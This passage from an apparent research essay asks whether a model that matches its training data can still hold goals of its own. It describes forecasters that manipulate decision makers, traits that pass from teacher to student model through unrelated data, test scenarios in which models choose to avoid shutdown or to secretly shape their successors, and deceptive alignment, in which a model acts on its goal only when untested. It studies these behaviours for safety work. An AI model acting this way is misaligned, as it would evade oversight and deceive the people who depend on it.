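| Q-learning on immediate reward, no outer loop (second test) | In 10 of 30 runs, from a special starting point |

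The first row is consistent with the gradient argument. The second shows that developers could lose that argument's protection just by keeping the learners with the best records, even without changing the objective or passing a gradient through the world.

Population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every step, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also relies on a correlation between steps, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step and is now receiving the benefit. In their example, one learner in a population of five cooperators starts to defect. It earns 0.5, and the outer loop copies it over another learner. On the next step it earns −0.5, the lowest reward in the group, and the outer loop overwrites it. Defection therefore doesn't take over, even though it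 always increases the immediate reward.

The Q-learning result supports this explanation. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and here it ignored future rewards. Because its current move usually matched its previous one, it sometimes credited cooperation with benefits that the previous move had earned. In the failing runs, its estimates for both actions stayed near −0.07, and much longer runs of 50,000 steps did not fix the problem. The failure is real but seems fragile, because the agent always learned to defect unless Krueger and colleagues started it with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and with cooperation as its previous move.

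In both tests, steering made immediate performance worse. Krueger and colleagues also explored a version of the second test in which cooperating doesn't lower the immediate reward, which is closer to a choice between self-confirming forecasts. The current reward depends only on the previous move, so on average it doesn't favor either action. But population-based training would still tend to copy learners that had cooperated, and nothing would counteract this. Selection should therefore matter most in this case, where the gradient argument doesn't predict either action.

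Developers could create the same pressure without any special algorithm. Suppose they run one bank model in each of two cities. The first forecasts a 0.1 probability of a run. The second forecasts 0.95 and has the lower loss, because panics are slightly more reliable in its city. If the developers keep the model with the lower loss, they keep the one that causes runs. Hudson likewise names economic competition as a possible source of steering.

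The third experiment simulated a service that recommends news articles to ten types of user. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster, but the users and their interests also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the users were typically all of one type. Population-based training produced more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy, but only when accuracy was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues built the effect on users into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can exploit such an effect but gives little evidence of how strong it is among real readers.

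They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets the benefits of its actions. In the two simple tests, this reduced steering to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setup with ten learners and selection after every step. It didn't help the recommender. The copies of the simulated audience became different over time, so the best recommendation in one was no longer the best in another.

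### Scoring forecasters against each other

Another remedy is to change the score so that a forecaster doesn't score higher when the world is more predictable. Hudson starts from conditional forecasts. Before publishing anything, the newspaper's editor could ask for the chance of a run given each headline he might print. An accurate forecaster would answer 0.1 for the headline giving a 10% risk and 0.9 for the one giving a 90% risk. The editor would then choose between the self-confirming forecasts himself.

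But this gives a forecaster who wants a high score a new way to manipulate him. Hudson takes an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, in which the better of two actions leads to a good outcome 50% of the time and the other 25% of the time. Under the log score (the log loss with its sign reversed), honest answers lead to the better action and an expected score of −0.69. If the forecaster claims that the better action has only a 20% chance of success, the decision maker picks the other one, and the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56 because that action's outcome is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule for a single forecaster can prevent this if it treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always takes the action that looks best.

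Hudson's solution uses two or more forecasters and gives each one its own score minus the average score of the others. If an action makes the outcome easier to predict, everyone's score rises equally and the gain cancels. The decision maker considers the most favorable forecast for each action and picks the action whose forecast is best. Suppose one of two forecasters claims 20% for the better action while the other honestly reports 50%. The decision maker still takes the better action, and the dishonest forecaster's expected score is about 0.22 below the other's. Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the decision maker gets his preferred action and all the forecasts for it are honest.

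Experiments in a toy environment matched the theory. Models that Hudson trained on the competitive score did not learn to manipulate, even in settings that rewarded it. The same training removed manipulation that models had already learned, and did so faster and more completely than taking away the incentive did.

The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and that the forecasters have reached an equilibrium. They also require the decision maker to trust the most optimistic forecast when forecasters disagree, which he may be unwilling to do. He can average the forecasts instead, but the basic guarantee then covers only two forecasters. In a larger group, the others can understate how good the best action is by so much that one honest forecaster can't correct the average. Forecasts for actions that nobody takes are even harder to keep honest, because there is no outcome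 to check them against. Hudson has a rule that makes honesty strictly best for these forecasts too, but it relies heavily on every forecaster knowing the true probabilities.

Competition also works only on forecasters that care about their scores. Suppose both forecasters are copies of one model that favors the worse action for reasons unrelated to its score, and both falsely claim 20% for the better one. The decision maker takes the worse action and each copy scores zero, the same as if both had been honest. Either could gain about 0.22 if it alone told the truth, so two score-seekers would not keep lying. But a copy that took that gain would give up the outcome it favors.

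## Can a preference persist in training data written by earlier models?

The bank forecasts altered later data by changing what depositors did. A language model can alter later data more directly, by writing it. Developers pick up model outputs from the web, and they also train new models on answers they generated with older ones. According to Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay on how current models may influence later ones, developers probably use such synthetic data to train almost every current language model. If a model's preference affects what it writes, its successors could learn the resulting pattern from their training data and match it exactly.

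### An excess that fades

In the first section's example, 20% of human short stories were about the sea, but a model wrote about the sea 30% of the time. Suppose that developers build a second model and take a share λ of its training stories from the first model and the rest from people. If the second model learns its data exactly, its share of sea stories is

(1 − λ) × 20% + λ × 30%

With λ = 0.3, the second model writes about the sea 23% of the time. A third model that learns from the second in the same way does so 20.9% of the time. The excess over human text is multiplied by λ each generation, so 10 points become 3, then 0.9. If λ were 0.9, the excess would take 22 generations to fall below one point. If models learned only from other models (λ = 1), it would never shrink.

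The second and third models match their own training data. The second writes 23% sea stories because 23% of the stories it learned from were about the sea. A tester would find the excess only by using human text as the baseline.

The excess does not show that the second model has a preference for sea stories. A trait persists if later models learn it from text that earlier models wrote. A model pursues a goal through this loop only if it writes or selects text because of what later models will learn from it. Suppose that every model had such a goal and wrote 10 points more sea stories than its data contained. The excess would then rise from 10 points to 13 and settle at about 14.3, or 10/(1 − 0.3), instead of fading. But the departure criterion would detect each model's 10-point departure from its own data.

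### Selection keeps the excess alive

An excess can also last without any model departing from its data, if something favors the trait between one generation and the next. Suppose that half of each training set is human text, in which 20% of stories are about the sea. The other half is model-written, and readers keep model stories about the sea twice as often as other model stories. If the current model writes about the sea with probability p, the next model does so with probability

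0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 2p/(1 + p)

If the first model matches human text, 20% of its stories are about the sea. The share rises to 26.7%, 31.1% and 33.7% in the next three models and eventually settles at 37%. At that point, 54% of the model stories that readers keep are about the sea, and averaging that with the 20% in human text gives 37% again. The model now matches its current training data, but its share of sea stories is 17 percentage points higher than in human text. That gap is about 0.85 nats in log-odds, larger than the 0.54 nats that looked suspicious in the first section.

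The first model in this sequence had no preference for the sea. If it had written 90% sea stories instead, the share would still have settled at 37%, so the final share depends on the readers' taste and not on how many sea stories the first model wrote.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes loops of this kind. In the paper's setup, a user sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the user's reward for that output. Developers then train the next model on the picks. The sea example is the case where K is very large, exp(r) is twice as high for sea stories, and humans wrote half the training data.

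Without human data, and again with K very large, the distribution after t rounds is

p_t(y) = p_0(y) · exp(t · r(y)) / Z

This is the tilted distribution from the first section, with the strength β growing by one each round. In the sea example, the odds of a sea story would double every round, so the share of sea stories would rise from 20% to 33%, 50% and 67% over the first three rounds and reach 99.6% after ten. The tenth model would show no preference when compared with its own training data. But a tester who compared it with the original human text would recover the users' reward r, up to a constant, and might interpret it as the model's own preference.

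Ferbach and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback with a weakening KL penalty produces the same result, although here each model only imitates its data and is never trained on a reward. They prove that the average of exp(r) keeps rising toward its maximum while its variance falls to zero. Human data limit the process. If users choose between pairs of outputs and models wrote a third of the training data, the KL divergence from the human distribution cannot exceed 0.69 nats.

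Their image experiments show how selection for one thing can produce a lasting shift in another. In each round, a program generated 50,000 small pictures and kept 2,500 for retraining. When the selection favored pictures that a classifier labeled as planes, planes came to dominate. In a second experiment, the selection favored pictures of any class that the classifier was confident about. The ten classes still became steadily more unequal, presumably because some were easier for the classifier to recognize. A tester could have found a consistent shift toward certain classes compared with the original pictures, although nobody had selected for them. When real pictures made up two thirds of the data, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average confidence still rose.

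### When the readers change too

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to users who come to like what they often see, so that their tastes drift toward the current model's output. They prove that, with only model-written data, the system can lock in on any single kind of output that has a large enough initial advantage.

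They also ran 20 rounds of retraining on pictures from the same ten classes, with simulated users. Planes rose from about 10% of the pictures to over 95% when the users initially preferred planes, and the model shifted toward cats when they initially preferred cats. As with self-confirming predictions, the outcome depended on the starting point, and the final data supported whichever outcome occurred.

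Real pictures again weakened the effect. With 90% real pictures in each training set, the classes stayed nearly equal from either start. With half real pictures and users who first preferred planes, four of the other classes each made up between 5.9% and 7.7% of the output in the last round, compared with 10% in the real data. Real data limited this shift but didn't remove it, as with the 37% share of sea stories.

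Wei and colleagues prove that enough real data leads to the same outcome from any starting point, but the proof applies only when models wrote a very small share of the data. That share can never be more than a sixth, and for users as selective as those in the experiments, it must be less than one part in ten billion. They acknowledge that these are worst-case figures, and their experiments suggest that much less real data is enough, although they mostly ran each setting once.

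Developers and users both select training data. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models a loop in which a model's owner and the public both curate its outputs. It identifies three long-run results: collapse onto a consensus, a lowest-common-denominator compromise, and refinement led by the owner. Here, as in the other two studies, the preferences driving the loop belong to the people who select the data. The models acquire the traits those people select for, but they don't pursue anything through the loop.

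### Repeated training of language models

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits grow stronger when language models learn from their predecessors. They gave a model one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity. They then used its outputs to train a fresh copy of the original model, used that copy's outputs to train another fresh copy, and so on.

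This is the first sea example with λ = 1, so exact learning would keep each trait constant. Most traits stayed level or faded. With enough examples in each round, a mystical, effusive tone lasted for at least 20 rounds. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as growing if it rose at least 15 points on a 100-point scale by the fourth round or later. In experiments where the models wrote free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials met this threshold.

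Growth in the chat experiments was fragile. Roe and colleagues took one case where optimism had grown and repeated it ten times with different random seeds, and the optimism did not grow in any of the repeats. Growth also tended to make the text less coherent, and the optimistic model ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

A different training method, direct preference optimization, made traits grow reliably. Roe and colleagues trained each model to favor its predecessor's answers over the original model's, and they started each round from the predecessor, so each round pushed further from the original. When they restarted from the original model every time, the growth mostly disappeared. They had decided in advance which answers counted as better, so the result shows that training amplified a trait, not that a model tried to preserve it.

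Roe and colleagues note, however, that developers also use earlier models to rank or select training examples. A model with a goal could pursue it through these selections without its own writing departing from its training data. Suppose the model in the 37% example does the readers' job and keeps sea stories twice as often because it wants later models to write more of them. Its own stories would match its training data exactly, and only its selections would reveal the preference. None of these experiments gave a model such a goal or tested for one.

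### Traits in unrelated data

So far, the trait has been visible in the text that later models learned from, but it need not be. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the phenomenon in 2025 in a paper called *Subliminal Learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, summarize the standard experiment:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
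2. A program discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. The researchers train a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the remaining sequences.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues also used computer code and written reasoning instead of numbers, and transmitted broader misbehavior as well as animal preferences. Their number filter removed 23% to 38% of the data, and they trained each student on 10,000 of the remaining examples, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026).

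They also proved a theorem that partly explains the effect. If the teacher and student start from the same network, a small enough step toward imitating the teacher, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher as measured by the teacher's own loss. The same internal values affect how the network continues numbers and how it talks about animals, so adjusting them to fit the numbers can also change what it says about animals.

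This matters for the departure criterion because the student could match its training data perfectly and still change its answers about animals, which don't appear in the data. A tester who looked only at numbers would see nothing unusual in the student and very little in the teacher. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. Given one sequence of each kind, it would pick out the teacher's about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, though a better classifier might do better. Nief and colleagues cite evidence that the trait changes the teacher's numbers at only a few positions, and that the effect disappears when students don't train on those positions.

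Outside the number task, the departure can be very large. In one of van der Weijden and colleagues' experiments, a student that had learned from the numbers of a Trump-loving teacher named Donald Trump as its favorite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with about 0.06% for a student that had learned from ordinary numbers. To detect this preference, a tester needs to ask about politicians and use a baseline other than the numbers the student trained on.

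### How reliably the traits pass on

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, transmission required the teacher and student to share a base model or to behave very similarly. Nief and colleagues report that transmission was reliable with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but that with the smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B it worked only for preferences for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

Van der Weijden and colleagues replicated the effect in Qwen, but found a weaker one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals, and traits passed on better through sequences of numbers than through sequences of chess moves. The effect was sometimes reversed, as when Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after learning from teachers that preferred them.

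Nief and colleagues argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves the original network unchanged and learns a small set of adjustments to it. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of adjustments and vanished when they trained the whole network. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one setup, a student named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the prompt used in training but in 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original rate of 8.9%. A developer who trains a whole network on mixed data might therefore see no transmission, although OpenAI doesn't disclose which training method produced the strongest results.

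Vo and colleagues trained three Qwen teachers to favor owls and followed this preference through ten generations. Each later model was a fresh copy of Qwen trained only on numbers its predecessor had generated. The teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, the first students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 attempts. These rates may be higher than is typical, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers based on how much of their output passed the filter.

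When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation models mentioned owls in none of 180 answers. But the models' internal values still differed from the original's in the same direction as the owl teachers' did. The researchers then took the difference between each tenth-generation model and the original and added it, at high strength, to the internal values of an untrained copy. With no system prompt, that copy mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, so the trait was still present in the tenth-generation models even though their own answers gave no sign of it.

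### Whether the student likes what the teacher likes

A student that says "owl" more often might only have learned to associate more things with owls. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), researchers trained students on numbers from teachers that loved, merely thought about, or hated a given animal or color, then examined how the students represented unrelated images. Those representations moved closer to the animal or color by a similar amount in all three cases.

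The students' text answers showed more clearly whether their teachers loved or hated something. Students of owl-loving teachers named owls as their favorite 9% of the time, compared with 0% for students of owl-hating teachers. For the color crimson, the figures were 65% and 3%. But students whose teachers hated a word still gave it a higher probability than the original model did, so a tester who measured only that probability could mistake an inherited dislike for a preference.

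*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may acquire a trait related to the teacher's rather than the same one. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of teachers that preferred wolves often named the wolverine. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the effect to models that also process images, and finds it stronger when students train on more of the teacher's data.

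These experiments all show traits that persist. The researchers gave the teacher its liking for owls, and the theorem implies that this liking can affect the student whether or not the teacher intends it. A teacher that wrote its numbers to influence the student would be pursuing a goal through the training data, but nothing in the experiments suggests that any teacher did this.

### Texts about how AI behaves

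A model can also pick up a trait from descriptions of systems like itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one version and well in those for the other. Other language models wrote these documents, but the researchers decided how the AI in each should behave.

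They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options. The misaligned option usually offered the AI some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The table shows how often the models chose it before any further training:

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
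| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second column is the better test of a general change, because Tice and colleagues had written thousands of documents for each scenario in the first column. Examples of good behavior had a large effect in the second column, while examples of bad behavior had none.

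These models were doing what prediction training rewards. A predictor trained on many accounts of AI systems resisting shutdown should predict that the next AI assistant will resist too, and when the predictor also generates the assistant's words, the assistant does resist. Its choices could therefore match the training data and still be dangerous. If people then wrote about the misbehavior, later models would learn from those accounts, but Tice and colleagues did not test this.

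Further training weakened the differences without removing them. All four models received the same training in helpful and safe conversation. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time in the covered scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with documents about badly behaved AI now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target, but they also found that some ways of adding documents about bad behavior made the final model worse.

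Forethought expects developers to be able to override most inherited behavior that is narrow and easy to notice by training on examples of the opposite. Abstract attitudes and goals might be harder to change. One objection is that synthetic answers needn't carry the writer's values, because developers mostly choose them for solving problems. Forethought replies that a student model can acquire its teacher's intentions even after researchers remove every example of the teacher acting on them. This would mean that a model can inherit a goal, but not that the teacher wrote its answers in order to pass the goal on.

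One of Tice and colleagues' scenarios comes closer to that possibility. In it, the model imagines designing its own successor and must choose between giving the successor the goals the developers specified and secretly making it loyal to the model's own values. An AI that chose the second option in a real project would be pursuing a goal through the loop. But the models in this study only chose between two written answers, and their choices could reflect training text about AI systems as easily as a preference for controlling their successors.

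## What does a match with the training data rule out?

An exact match with the training data determines how often a model acts in a given way, but does not show why. If people make a threat one time in 1,000 in some context, a model that matches them exactly does too, whatever its preferences. The same is true of longer plans, because the probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of its steps. This assumes that the world responds to the model as it would to a person. It also assumes a fixed data distribution, so it does not cover the bank forecasts.

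Cohen and Hutter (2025) base an argument about human extinction on this guarantee in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would then accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human. One reply is that no human has gained such control partly because none has been able to. If nobody in the data has that much power, a match with the data can't show what an imitator would do with it. The argument then depends on a guess about how people would behave in that position, which may well be right but which no recorded behavior confirms.

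### A bound for an imitator that is still learning

A real learner starts out ignorant and never matches its training data exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, ask what we can still guarantee about such a learner in a world that never resets after a mistake. Their imitator starts with a weighted list of possible models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it watches the demonstrator act. At each step it considers only the leading models. A model is leading if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all likelier models. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

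Suppose the demonstrator is a salesman, and the two leading models predict that he lies to a customer 1% and 5% of the time. The imitator lies on its own 1% of the time, tells the truth 95% of the time and asks the salesman for help the remaining 4%. If the first model is right, the total chance of a lie is 1% + 4% × 1%, or 1.04%. As long as the true model is among the leading ones, the imitator never picks an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. Asking for help can raise the total slightly, and these small increases multiply over many steps.

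The theorem needs several conditions. The true model of the demonstrator must be on the list. The demonstrator and the environment must not react to whether a person or the imitator chose an action. And α must be well below w, the weight the imitator gave the true model at the start, because the true model is only certain to stay among the leading ones with probability at least 1 − α/w. Now let P be the probability of some bad event over t steps if the demonstrator had acted throughout, and let A be the number of possible actions. The probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays among the leading ones is at most

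S / [log(S/27P) − 3 log log(1 + (S/27P)^(1/3))]³, where S = t² · A · (24/w + 12) / α³

The bound goes to zero as P does, but very slowly. In a generous case with two actions, 100 steps, w = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the bound falls below 1 only if P is less than about 1 in 10^923. Even then, there is up to a 10% chance that the true model drops out at some point, and the bound doesn't cover that case. Lowering α reduces this chance, but each tenfold reduction in α makes S a thousand times larger.

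In practice such an imitator may do far better than the bound. In a toy simulation by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, it learned to recommend restaurants to clients who would quit if the recommendations stopped fitting their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. The theorem is therefore best understood as a proof that some imitator can keep unlikely events unlikely, and it doesn't provide a usable safety margin. It does not apply to an ordinary language model, which doesn't ask a person for help when it is unsure.

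### Contexts that users choose

A model can match the training data in every context and still differ from it overall. Suppose that con men wrote 0.1% of the texts in the training data, that 90% of their texts contain a lie about money, and that 0.01% of other texts do. Such lies then appear in about 0.1% of all texts. If half of the model's users ask it to continue a con man's letter, lies about money will appear in about 45% of its outputs. The model still matches the data in each context, but its users ask for con men's writing far more often than it occurs in the data.

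Users can also write contexts that nobody has written before. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes this as an advantage of predicting people over simply imitating them: a predictor could produce outputs that no human in its data would have produced, because it might predict that people who would produce them will exist under some condition. For example, a user could give it the title page of a chemistry thesis dated 2045. The continuation should still be something a human could conceivably write, but the data contain no continuation of that page, so the model has no recorded frequency to match.

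A user can also give a model the same prompt many times. Suppose that 1% of people would write a threatening letter in some situation and the other 99% never would. If we pick one person at random and put them in that situation 100 times, there is a 99% chance that they never write a threat. A model that matches the group will write one in 1% of attempts, so 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one.

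Scale matters for similar reasons. A person who makes 100 decisions a day for 30 years makes about 1.1 million, so he might do something that has a one-in-a-million chance per decision once in his career. Copies of a model that together made a billion decisions a day would do it about 1,000 times a day. Each copy would be as safe as the person, but institutions that can cope with one such act in a career may not cope with 1,000 a day.

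### Differences too small to notice

No tester can confirm an exact match. Suppose people mention a certain bank in 1.0% of their answers to a question, and a tester wants to know whether a model mentions it in 1.1%. If he accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, he needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001² ≈ 78,000

answers from the model. This assumes that he already knows the human rate. If he has to estimate it from an equally large sample of human answers, he needs about 163,000 of each. For a tenfold rarer event, the same relative difference takes about ten times as many samples, so telling one in a million from 1.1 in a million would take nearly 800 million. People also rarely write many continuations of exactly the same text. The tester would have to pool similar contexts, where shifts in opposite directions could cancel out.

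A difference this small might seem harmless, but differences add up over a long output. Suppose that the model's probabilities diverge from the data by an average of 0.001 nats per token, a token being a word or piece of a word. Here the average is of log(q/p) over the model's own outputs. For a choice between two equally likely words, 0.001 nats amounts to choosing one of them 52.2% of the time instead of 50%. Over 1,000 tokens, the total is 1 nat. If an event has probability p in the data and q under the model, the total must be at least

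q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

If people would end a 1,000-token negotiation in a sale 5% of the time (p = 0.05), a model with a total divergence of 1 nat from the data could do so up to about 55% of the time (q ≈ 0.55).

That is the worst case, in which the whole divergence goes toward the sale. But even a crude method comes fairly close. If a coin lands heads 52.2% of the time, then over 1,000 tosses it has about a 40% chance of reaching a number of heads that a fair coin reaches only 5% of the time. A weak preference that pushes every word slightly in the same direction could have a much larger effect on the whole text than on any single word.

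Training also reduces a different divergence, the average of log(p/q) over human text, where p is the human probability and q is the model's. Suppose people never do something in a certain context, and a model does it 1% of the time. In that context, this divergence is only about 0.01 nats, while the reverse divergence, the average of log(q/p) over the model's text, is infinite. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) note in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that when a model learns to imitate a trusted person, we can typically expect only the first divergence to be small. Nobody knows the exact entropy of human text, so we can't tell how large the first divergence still is, even when the loss is very low.

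Cao and Vempala (2025) give a more encouraging theoretical result in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. They prove that minimizing the loss of a recurrent network, which processes text in order and carries a memory forward, leads to a model that no test of limited size can distinguish from the data by more than a chosen tolerance. Each test takes a passage of human text and the next k tokens, then outputs yes or no. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs yes for the model's continuations and for human ones. If the advantage is a, tilting the model's probabilities against the outputs that the test flags would lower the loss by at least a²/(4k) nats per token, which is 0.00025 nats for a = 0.1 and k = 10. A model that cannot be improved this way must therefore pass the test.

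However, the advantage is an average over passages from the training distribution, so with a tolerance of 0.01, a model could behave in a way people never do after 1% of passages and still satisfy the theorem. The proof also assumes that training finds the lowest loss a network of a given size can reach, which real training doesn't guarantee.

### How closely base models match their data

Base models come closest on short answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations on models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. They drew 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In this sense, a calibrated model's most common answer is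 right on, for example, 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small models did about as well as large ones. Nakkiran and colleagues give an explanation similar to the one Cao and Vempala give for their theorem. A systematically overconfident model could lower its loss with a simple adjustment, and training would probably make that adjustment, provided that the model can predict from the question how its answers will be distributed. This condition often fails when a model reasons step by step. Base models that reasoned this way on math problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even though many individual attempts gave other answers.

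Later training often spoiled the calibration. A version of Mistral-7B that had learned from example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but it became significantly miscalibrated after further training on preferences between answers. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar loss of variety for prompts that state the odds, like the choice between white and purple in the first section. Across three sets of problems, tuning reduced the average entropy of the open models' answers to between 42% and 55% of what the stated odds imply.

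A model's text matches the training data less well as it gets longer. If a model matched the data exactly, the entropy of its own text would equal its log loss on human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the two for base models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to coding problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The entropy of their text rose above their log loss on human text, and the gap grew as the text got longer. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported such a rise in GPT-2, a much smaller model.

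For articles and stories, a model ten times as large has a gap only about 11% smaller, at the average rate that Cao and colleagues measured. For code, the same increase roughly halves the gap. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model occasionally produces something that appeared only once in its training data, then has to continue from a context it had little training on. Rare items are more common in ordinary prose than in code, which would explain the difference.

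This drift also shows how the departure criterion can mislead. Because the drift goes in the same direction in articles, stories and code, a tester who applied the criterion mechanically might conclude that base models prefer disorder, although accumulated error is a much more likely explanation. The drift could also hide a real preference of similar size, unless the tester knew which part of the departure came from error.

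Theory doesn't rule out a much larger gap. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) derives a worst-case limit on the difference between a model's loss on the data and the entropy of its own text. For a model within 0.001 nats per token of the data, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of 1,000 tokens, the limit is about 15,300 nats. Completely random text of that length has an entropy of only about 10,800 nats, so the limit rules out nothing in this case.

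Calibration also leaves out much of what a tester would want to know. Nakkiran and colleagues' measure concerns only the most common answer. A model could be right on 70% of the questions where it was 70% confident and name the same company in every wrong answer. Calibration can also hide errors that average out. If a model assigns 20% in every context, while the true rate is 10% in half of them and 30% in the other half, it is perfectly calibrated but wrong in every context. A model's text could also have the same entropy as human text while favoring different subjects. These studies show that base models are often close to their data in some respects, but none tested for a consistent tilt toward an outcome.

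### Goals that act only where nobody has tested

More samples from the same contexts would eventually reveal any of the departures discussed so far, but not one that happens only in other contexts. The best-known example is deceptive alignment, an argument that Cohen and Hutter trace to a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Suppose a model has a goal of its own and can recognize when it is in training. If it acted on the goal there, its predictions would get worse, and training would change it. So it predicts accurately until it judges that training is over and that its outputs have real effects, then begins to pursue the goal. Its record on the training data would look the same as an honest predictor's. Researchers disagree about whether gradient descent would produce such a model, and Cohen and Hutter reject the argument.

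A proof by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues shows why more data of the same kind wouldn't help. They consider an ideal Bayesian predictor that includes every computable model of a person and gives shorter programs more weight. For each model, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then pursues a goal. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second model starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. Both make the same predictions until the event occurs, so no amount of data from before then changes that ratio.

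Training a model for reward, with a KL penalty for departing from the predictor, could amplify even a behavior to which the predictor gives a millionth of its weight. Suppose the ideal predictor gives that much weight to pursuing the reward regardless of the consequences after an event without precedent. A model that does exactly this incurs a total penalty of at most about 14 nats, however long it runs. Cohen and colleagues also prove that simple events without precedent never run out, and they compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

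A deceptively aligned model departs from the data distribution when it acts on its goal, at least if we can say what people would have done in those contexts. The departure criterion would therefore classify it correctly, and the test would miss its goal only because the tester never sampled those contexts. A forecaster who publishes 0.9 because he wants bank runs, or an imitator whose wish to survive matches that of the people in its data, may never depart from the distribution. Unlimited testing against the data would reveal the deceptive model's goal, but not the forecaster's or the imitator's.

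The tester's chance of finding the goal depends on how he picks contexts. If a model acts on its goal in one context in 100,000, and he samples 10,000 contexts at random, he will miss it about 90% of the time. With 300,000, he will miss it about 5% of the time. But if the model acts on its goal only when it has good evidence that nobody is testing it, more ordinary tests may not help. He would have to make a test that the model can't tell from real use, or look for the goal inside the network.

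## Which other tests could find a purpose that shows no departure?

A tester can find the imitator's preference for survival or the forecaster's preference for bank runs only by comparing the outputs with something other than the training data, changing the model's situation, or examining the network.

### Scoring behavior against a goal

In the three-action example, the imitator's preference reappeared once the tester compared its choices with random ones. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) develop this comparison into a general measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Following Dennett, they hold that we may attribute a goal to a system to the extent that this helps us predict its behavior.

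The tester picks a utility function and predicts that the system takes action d in situation s with probability

π_β(d|s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / Z(s)

Here U(d, s) is the expected utility of the action, β sets how reliably the system picks good actions, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Among all the ways of reaching a given average utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible about the system beyond its goal. With n options, the score is

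max over β of the average of [log π_β(d|s) − log(1/n)]

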